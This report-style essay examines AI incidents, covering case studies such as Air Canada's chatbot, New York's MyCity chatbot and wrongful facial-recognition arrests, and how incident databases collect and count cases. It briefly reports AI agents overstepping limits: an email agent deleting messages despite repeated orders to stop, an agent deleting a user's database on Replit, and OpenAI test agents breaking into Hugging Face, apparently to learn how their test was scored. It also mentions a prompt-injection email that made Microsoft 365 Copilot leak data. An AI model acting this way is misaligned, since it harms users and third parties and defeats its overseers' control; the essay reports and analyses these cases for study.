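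An incident can qualify without involving deception. In one case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. The agent failed to do its job properly, whether or not it had a goal of its own. Much of what newspapers reported as AI rebelling may therefore support the plainer worry that people are giving agents work the agents can't do reliably.

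Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring by having two experts rate 52 posts. Claude's scores agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This shows that Claude reads a post much as an expert would, but even an expert can't tell from a screenshot what the user left out. The researchers told Claude to score cautiously and treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, but they accept that some reports may still be inauthentic.

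Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by 1.3, so it's unlikely that people were merely complaining more. But they may have been using agents more, which would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as well as before. The researchers mention this possibility and add that users may have become better at posting evidence. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agent sessions took place, so the observatory can't calculate a harm rate.

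If the observatory was still counting in the same way, July's total of more than 300 was similar to the 319 it had found in the 32 days to March 12, unless the exact figure was far above 300. June, at roughly half of July's total, would then have been a quiet month, making the July "surge" less alarming than a doubling from a peak.

Other records of the same summer give quite different counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in May, June and July combined. The OECD's monitor found the press coverage of the observatory's July figures and filed all of the roughly 300 cases as a single AI incident (*Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, OECD, 2026).

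## Case studies of systems that failed at their task

Court rulings and official audits are better evidence about a single AI failure than a headline or a screenshot, because the organisation that ran the system usually had a chance to respond. They also tend to record what the organisation promised and what it checked, which news reports often leave out.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares after a death in the family. According to a chatbot on the site, Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused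 to pay.

In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still wouldn't pay, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had carelessly given wrong information, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found for Moffatt on every point and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

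Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline never explained this argument, which Rivers wrote in effect treated the chatbot as, in his words, "a separate legal entity". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate than another, and shouldn't have to check one part against another.

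The case may not be an AI failure, though people often cite it as one. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the ruling leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its answer may have come from a script that an employee got wrong. The reasoning about responsibility would be the same either way, but the case is weak evidence about what AI can do.

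### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, presented a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It drew on more than 2,000 city web pages and was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together online. According to the City of New York's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said owners would never again have to go "page to page" for information. Adams promised "accurate and correct information", because the chatbot could use only sources the city knew to be accurate.

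A language model generates new text for each answer, so even when its sources are correct, it can misstate them or fill a gap with something that appears in none of them. Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024. According to its answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong.

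The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Kim had brought up the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government."

The city left the chatbot running. Adams said his administration was identifying the problems and would fix them. Officials improved some answers, seemingly narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to keep it online "reckless and irresponsible".

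The repairs seem to have replaced some wrong answers with missing ones. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes how the chatbot told auditors it had no information on where a restaurant could put its trash, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Changing the word order of a question about summer camps, or writing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the result. The chatbot did not answer 23 of the 48 questions that the city's technology office had said it should have answered.

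The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the wrong number, and that dividing by all the questions people asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 rated the answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the office said that about 2% of all responses drew a complaint. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the chatbot failed. Unhappy users are probably more likely to leave a rating, but people who leave none aren't necessarily happy, and some won't know their answer was wrong.

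When the auditors asked for evidence of testing, the office produced a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It said it already tested the chatbot for flaws and rejected a recommendation to do so in a structured way. It also had no plans to move the chatbot out of "beta", the stage for trying out unfinished software, although the public had by then been using it for two years.

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said ending it could save money. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build. Neither the auditors nor The Markup named a business that had broken the law by following the chatbot's advice, so the clearest documented losses are the money spent on the chatbot and the time of people who got no useful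 answer.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The voice bot behind Commonwealth Bank's cancelled job cuts went live in June 2025 with the fairly narrow task of finding out what callers wanted and passing them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries would free its staff for complicated ones.

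Less than two months later, the bank announced the job cuts. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced the number of calls, while workers could see calls going up. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

The bank then conceded in a statement to Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). According to the Finance Sector Union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

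Commonwealth Bank wrongly forecast how many people it would need, and it had very little experience of the bot in use when it did so. This does not show that the bot was bad at sorting calls. Suppose that calls rise from 10,000 to 13,000 a week and a bot deals with 2,000 of them. The bot is working, but the staff have 11,000 calls to answer, more than before.

The affected workers spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs. One of them, Kathryn Sullivan, had been at the bank for 25 years and had spent the last few teaching another of its chatbots how to respond to customers. At the annual meeting in October 2025 she said that some of the jobs offered back were different from the ones people had lost, according to Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025). The chairman, Paul O'Malley, told her that the bank had made a mistake.

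The bank kept automating after its reversal in 2025. By May 2026 its text chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, and a contractor in Johannesburg had reportedly cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The resolved conversations may include some where the customer gave up. But if the figure is even roughly right, the reversal is poor evidence that AI can't do this kind of work, and much better evidence that a large company will cut jobs before finding out whether it still needs the people.

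### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos of him through facial recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. Dillon is a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photo out of a lineup, and Jacksonville Beach police obtained a warrant and arrested him in August 2024.

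That account comes from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida. The ACLU represents Dillon in a lawsuit filed in June 2026, so its description of what the police did is an allegation. Dillon spent a night in jail and faced prosecution for months before prosecutors dropped the charges. He is seeking damages and changes in how police use the technology.

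The lawsuit also alleges that investigators treated a 93% similarity score as a near-certain identification, according to Hoodline's *AI Mix-Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff With Wrong Arrest Lawsuit* (2026). A similarity score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. If police searched a database of ten million faces, and one innocent person in a million looked enough like the suspect to score 93% or more, the search would return about ten innocent people on average. The real suspect might not be in the database.

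The lineup was not independent confirmation. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the surveillance photos, and a witness who had seen that man might well choose Dillon for the same reason.

Police had other evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. The suspect was a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence plate records did not find his car near the restaurant. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, police left all of this out of the warrant application, so the judge could not consider it.

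Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in 2021 on a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited, after facial recognition software flagged her as a possible match for a bank fraud suspect. She spent six months in jail, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when they have evidence that it is wrong. It can also make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. It is one reason having a person check an AI system often helps less than expected. Automation bias may also explain why lawyers have filed citations that a chatbot made up without checking them, since looking up a case takes only a few minutes.

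If the allegations are true, Dillon's arrest fits the pattern of automation bias, because police discounted several facts that contradicted the software's lead. But detectives also keep pursuing suspects suggested by an anonymous tip or a colleague's hunch despite contrary evidence, so the same thing might have happened without a computer. Showing that the software was responsible would require comparing how police treat a facial recognition match with how they treat an equally weak lead from a person. Automation bias also doesn't excuse leaving facts out of a warrant application.

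Moffatt's case is different. An airline's website is a sensible place to look for the airline's policy, and nothing suggested that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on it reasonable. Calling that reliance automation bias would blame the customer for a mistake that the airline was much better placed to catch.

Two cases from early 2026 show how much can depend on the person checking a system's output. In January, an onboard navigation system reportedly directed a double-decker bus in Spokane, Washington, to a low bridge, and seven people were hurt, according to Atherton. The driver may have trusted the directions over the view through the windscreen, or may have had no time to react. In February, a sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, nearly led to a dialysis patient receiving intravenous fluids, which can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys can't remove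 the excess. A clinician stepped in to prevent the treatment. The clinician presumably knew enough about the patient to doubt the alert and had the authority to overrule it, and a human check needs both to be effective.

### Causes the cases share

In several of these cases, the organisation deployed a system without good evidence that it could do the specific job. New York's chatbot failed on ordinary questions that city staff could have asked it before launch. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence that it had taken reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy. Commonwealth Bank cut jobs before it had observed its bot over a few months of changing demand. Waymo's school bus recall showed that repairs need testing too.

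The people who noticed the failures were mostly outsiders, such as a grieving customer and two newsrooms, or people with little power inside the organisation, such as call centre staff. This is a reason to doubt that companies will spot their own errors. But the pattern may partly reflect which cases become public, because a company that catches a mistake early has little reason to publish it.

Organisations also left users to check the answers. Air Canada expected Moffatt to compare the chatbot's answer with another page. New York promised business owners that they wouldn't have to search the city's web pages, then warned them that its chatbot's answers might be wrong. Anyone who took the warning seriously would have had to search those pages anyway. A warning can still make sense when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a chatbot that points a restaurant owner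 to the right regulation saves her time, provided that she reads the regulation.

Police use of facial recognition involves a similar handover. The software returns a "possible match", and investigators are supposed to check whether it is the right person. This can work well if they look for evidence against the match as well as for it. If they don't, they can arrest the wrong person, and whoever ran the search can avoid blame by pointing out that the match was only "possible".

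These cases can show how particular failures happened. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute without the promise of a reduced fare, which ties the loss to the wrong answer. The cases are weaker evidence that poor testing causes failures in general, because many chatbots that work acceptably may have been tested just as poorly before launch, and nobody audits those. Finding out would require comparing deployments that failed with similar ones that didn't.

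Case studies are even less useful for measuring how often AI fails. According to Yu and Wessler's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, Williams was the fourteenth person known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after police relied on facial recognition. That count leaves out anyone who never learned that software had flagged them, and it doesn't include how many searches police ran. Fourteen wrongful arrests in a thousand searches would be a far higher failure rate than fourteen in ten million, though the wrong done to each person would be the same.

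### When the system is capable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

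This was an accident in that no person intended the harm. But it doesn't support the worry that AI systems are too incompetent for their jobs, because the agents were good at hacking and used that skill on a company they had no permission to attack. A better chatbot would have told Moffatt the correct refund policy, but better hacking agents might have done more damage to Hugging Face.

The two problems partly overlap, because staying within agreed limits is part of most jobs. An agent that ignores those limits is unreliable however skilled it is. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database on Replit also went beyond what its user had allowed. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems, so the barriers failed at their task even though the agents were capable. Testing the agents' ability to do the work would not have revealed that weakness. OpenAI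 also needed to test the barriers against agents that were good at getting through them.

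## What the incident databases record

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database, and Robert Dillon's arrest is incident 1545. The database also includes a delivery robot that reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago and a fake video of the Irish prime minister promoting an investment scam. Published counts of AI incidents come from databases like this one, so anyone citing them needs to know how events are added and what counts as one entry.

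### From news report to incident number

Incident 2 in the database concerns a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how several news reports are combined into one incident. According to one of these reports, 54 workers needed treatment, while according to another, 24 were sent to hospital. The incident's summary uses the figure of 24.

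Anyone can submit a report. The form asks for the article's address, title, author, dates and full text. An editor then applies five tests, which Atherton and McGregor set out:

1. There was a specific event.
2. It involved an identifiable AI system.
3. The AI helped cause the harm.
4. Somebody or something suffered harm, or nearly did.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

These tests leave room for judgment. One of the Amazon reports blamed a robot and the other an "automated machine", and not every automated machine uses AI.

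If a source describes a danger but no event, such as a paper about a theoretical attack, editors file it as an "issue", which is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard. They leave out stories in which AI was only in the background. For example, if a company collects employee data to train AI and then exposes the data through weak access controls, the leak isn't an AI incident. Editors can remove an incident later if new reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

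Next, the editor checks whether the event is already in the database. If it is, the editor adds the new article to the existing record, along with any later lawsuit, recall or apology. A new event gets a new number. If it involves the same system as an earlier incident, with similar causes and harms, the editor can file it as a "variant" of that incident. Editors do this matching by hand. Russo and colleagues proposed software that would rank existing incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report, to help editors find matches faster.

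Grouping reports by incident stops a famous failure from being counted dozens of times, but incidents still vary widely in size. One incident involves a man in Indore, India, who reportedly lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice. Another involves Discord's moderation software, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. A third involves a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

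Long-running harms are even harder to count. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and editors could defend treating the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to file a source as an issue if it shows a statistical pattern but no identifiable events. This keeps the archive tidy, but some evidence of systemic harm is never recorded as an incident.

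The editor completes the record with a summary of about 500 characters, a date, and the names or types of the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever was harmed. The date is normally when the harm happened, not when the report arrived. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest entered the database in 2026.

Researchers can later classify incidents in more detail. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, describes what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault probably caused the incident. The second scheme is more useful for judging whether AI systems can do their jobs, but when Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database had this classification.

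### Collections built in other ways

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process used since November 2024. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

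The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. An event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It also collects them for only four days after an event, and warns that the software will probably misclassify later articles as separate events. A car crash that is reported again when the case reaches court could be counted twice.

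*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the AIAAIC Repository as curated by hand. The repository covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and it includes "controversies" as well as incidents, so an event can qualify because people objected to it. Its entries have tended to be less detailed than those in the AI Incident Database. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) lists only a year as AIAAIC's date for each event, while the AI Incident Database had fields for start and end dates.

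The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity, and collects no reports of its own.

Kumar and colleagues' registry covers AI agents, systems that act through tools or with authority someone has given them. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic papers, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. Each record needed a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supported it. They excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they didn't meet this requirement.

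The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. The first group includes the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database on Replit. The second includes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that a specially written email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. No customer is known to have been harmed by this flaw.

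### Why the totals are not comparable

| Collection | How entries get in | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports and editors review them | An event with alleged harm or near harm | Incident number 1828, mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models sort a news feed | An incident or a hazard | About 19,565, early December 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | People curate public sources | An incident or a controversy | More than 800 when Raji and colleagues drew their sample for 2012–2021 |
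| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model relabels entries from the AI Incident Database | The same incidents | Roughly 1,200, judging by its published percentages |
| Agent Incident Registry | Researchers search for disclosures about agents | An event or a demonstrated weakness | 487, September 5, 2026 |

The OECD monitor's total is more than ten times the highest number on the AI Incident Database's front page, but it includes entries that aren't accidents. Of 17 entries dated December 1 or 2, 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those nine were warnings or advice. They included the Danish central bank's concerns about financial stability, the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes, and a prediction that AI could make the value of houses and gold collapse. None of these describes a specific event in which AI did harm or nearly did, so none would meet the AI Incident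 Database's criteria.

The two collections also grow for different reasons. The OECD monitor held about 17,629 entries when its newest was dated September 14, 2026. From then to early December it grew by an average of about 25 entries a day, although some of these may be older events that the OECD is adding retrospectively. The OECD's description of its method gives both "around 10" and "on average 30" a day. The AI Incident Database grows at a pace that depends on how much its editors can research. Atherton's roundups show 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 and 148 for May to July 2026, and he notes that some of the later batch came from working through old reporting.

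Adding the totals would be more misleading than comparing them because it would count some incidents more than once. Every incident in MIT's tracker is already in the AI Incident Database, and much of the Agent Incident Registry probably overlaps with it too. The number 1828 is also not an exact count of incidents, because editors can merge duplicates and retire the extra numbers.

### What the entries are about

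Atherton sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten groups:

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation, without fraud | 12 |
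| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Scams, influence operations and sexual imagery, which are mostly misuse, make up 43% of the batch. Errors in formal records and failures of physical systems make up 25%, and are much closer to the worry about AI doing jobs it can't do. In one incident, Britain's Crown Prosecution Service reportedly filed false, apparently AI-generated citations in two extradition appeals. In another, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

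Atherton describes the groups as editorial groupings, not measures of how often each harm occurs. Their sizes depend partly on what an editor chooses to look for. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, he worked backwards through local coverage to find cases that the foreign press had missed. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 influence operations and one of the scams came from this search. Without those 15 incidents, the share for scams, influence operations and sexual imagery falls from 43% to 37%, and the share for formal records and physical systems rises from 25% to 28%.

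The groups also don't separate failure from misuse very well. At least nine incidents outside the two "failure" groups seem to involve a system getting its task wrong. For example, Grok, xAI's chatbot, reportedly labelled a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake, and faulty facial verification reportedly contributed to South Africans losing access to their social grants. Three incidents in the "failure" groups don't clearly belong there. In one, a Canadian politician reportedly read out a chatbot's leftover instructions in a speech, which was mostly the politician's fault.

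If we add the nine, remove the three and count all 11 chatbot cases as failures, the share is 36%. So incompetence explains only part of the record, even on a count that favours the worry.

MIT's labels show a similar pattern across the whole database. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those reported in 2025. The category for AI system safety, failures and limitations accounts for 22% overall. The model classed 51% of incidents as intentionally caused.

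The Agent Incident Registry looks different, largely because Kumar and colleagues left out deepfakes. They also left out non-generative systems that decide who is eligible for something, which removes some functionality failures. These are the routes by which its 487 records became public:

| Route | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempted attacks seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
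| Safety failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weaknesses reported by security researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

Only 184 of the records (38%) involve harm that actually happened, and 87 of those (47%) had no attacker. In these cases, agents did things like run destructive commands and publish things nobody had asked them to publish. These failures are the best support in any of these collections for the worry about unreliable agents, but safety tests can miss them. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 tests in InjecAgent involve an attacker planting instructions, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a customer's database when there is no attacker.

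The 47% is a share of the cases that Kumar and colleagues found, not the risk of using an agent. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked them. This can catch slips, but it can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

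### How well people and models agree on the labels

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents. They followed the same instructions as the language model and could use only the reports in the AI Incident Database. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each rating.

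For severity, the reviewers rated each incident on ten kinds of harm, which gave 100 ratings. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If two reviewers are one step apart on the scale, the penalty is 1. If they are two steps apart it is 4, and if they are three steps apart it is 9. The total penalty is then compared with the total that would be expected if the reviewers' ratings were paired at random:

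kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance, the two reviewers scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

The kappa of 0.31 for severity may understate how well the reviewers agreed. Most incidents probably cause few of the ten kinds of harm, and if both reviewers give mostly low ratings, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot. Even so, the score is a good reason not to read much into small differences in a chart of incident severity.

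The researchers then compared eight language models with the reviewers' final labels. On severity, type of risk and cause, several models agreed with those labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On the more detailed subtypes of risk, the models that fell short of this level of agreement did so by about one incident. The models did much worse on the AI Act levels, where four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best overall. Opus was also the most consistent when it classified the same incident three times, at 94% on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

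The comparison somewhat favors the models because the reviewers had settled their differences before anyone scored the models. A label that two people have discussed is likely to contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. A model could therefore match the final labels more closely than the reviewers had matched each other at first, without being a better judge than either of them.

To fix the problem with the AI Act levels, the researchers had Opus read the models' explanations for their ratings, especially those that differed from the human labels, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every scheme. But the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, so the improvement may not hold for other incidents. They plan a larger study that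 sets aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking.

The agreement rate for type of risk is based on only ten incidents, so changing one label moves it by ten percentage points. The labels for cause are based on 30 ratings, and all eight models scored well above the reviewers' level of agreement on them. MIT's finding that about half of incidents were intentional is therefore more trustworthy than its severity scores, at least as a summary of what the reports allege.

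## Why incident counts do not show how often AI fails

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), charts the AI Incident Database's total for each year since 2012. The total stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, adds a figure of 149 for 2023. It treats the series as evidence that harm is accelerating and that the gap is widening between how fast companies deploy AI and how well anyone can check that it is safe.

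There may well be such a gap, but the curve can't establish it, because a yearly total depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm rate × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose the use of AI doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the share of harms recorded in the database rose by a fifth. Recorded incidents would rise by a factor of 2.4, as they did from 149 to 362, without any system becoming less reliable. If use tripled instead, with the same rise in recording, the same totals would mean that the rate of harm had fallen by about a third.

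*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a way around it. Sean McGregor, a co-author, runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm has to pass before it shows up in a public database:

1. *Detection.* Somebody has to notice the harm. This removes slow and diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, since none of them can see what the model offers people elsewhere.
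2. *Attribution.* Somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. Only about 4,400 mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Some of those victims may have watched a fake video without realising it.
3. *Recording.* A record has to exist and survive. This removes harms in private conversations that people delete, and in places where no institution keeps files.
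4. *Disclosure and reporting.* Whoever has the record has to tell somebody. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and so do embarrassed victims. By one estimate, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of people who fall for mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.
5. *Capture.* The database has to pick up the report. This removes many events that only local media covered, or that nobody covered in English.
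6. *Scope.* The report has to fit the database's definition. This removes harms visible only as a statistical pattern.

A harm enters the database only if it passes all six filters. If half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, about 1.6% of all harms would be recorded. If 60% passed each one, about 4.7% would be, and the count would triple even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

The harms most likely to be counted are sudden and dramatic, obviously involve AI, and happen to English speakers with the means to complain. A fatal robotaxi crash is one example. Routine failures are much less likely to be counted. If software underpays thousands of benefit claimants by a few pounds each, the errors are dull and hard to spot, and a claimant who does spot one will probably blame a clerk.

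Which incidents get recorded also depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, although some search for them. A few contributors could therefore change the incident count by changing their reading habits.

### The Kosovo cluster

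An editor can also distort the incident count. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three after that, and 148 between May and July 2026. A graph of these figures would show a 36% jump in the last quarter.

Fifteen of those 148 incidents come from Atherton's search of local coverage in Kosovo. They include fake videos of voters arriving at an airport to support one candidate and an invented quarrel between two of the country's leaders. Without those fifteen incidents, the increase is 22%, and some of that may come from his work on older reports of chatbot harms.

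Kosovo probably had a burst of political fakes, since nine of the fifteen incidents date from the six weeks before its election on June 7, 2026. But other countries held elections that year without an editor searching their local news in the same way, so the cluster is very poor evidence of a worldwide surge.

Counting incidents by the date they happened, instead of the date an editor added them, removes some of the distortion. Six of the Kosovo incidents, for example, move back to 2025. But the totals for past years then keep growing as editors add older incidents. By the dates in Atherton's list, 41 of the 148 incidents happened in 2025. Stanford HAI had already published that year's total of 362 in April 2026, and 41 more would raise it by 11%. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the previous quarter's additions included Croatian deepfakes from as far back as 2023.

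Revisions like these may explain why people quote different growth rates for the same year. The rise from 233 to 362 is 55%, but the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives 46%. That figure would be right if the 2024 total had since grown to about 248, but it could also be a mistake.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their approach from epidemiology, where researchers also work with patchy reports and populations of unknown size. They start with a question that specifies four things: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The question "Is AI getting more dangerous?" specifies none of these, so no amount of data could answer it.

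The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources. If those don't exist either, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains.

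The directions in which exposure and the harm rate are moving then put the question into one of four classes:

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

These classes describe how the rate of harm is changing, not how much harm there is. A "mitigating" harm can be enormous, and its total can still grow if use grows faster than the harm rate falls.

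Abstention is an important part of the method because the data are often too poor to support an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on wrongful arrests after facial recognition. They could find a handful of documented cases a year, but nobody systematically counts the searches that state and local police run. They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake investment scams, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. Misuse cases make up a large part of the databases, and the method is not yet much use for them.

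### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 had the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

They first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one represented. The search found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides. For 2025 it found 12, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms in total. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests that had drawn out bad responses, and three were broader accounts. Two of the broader accounts, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters, accounted for nearly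 all of the estimated total.

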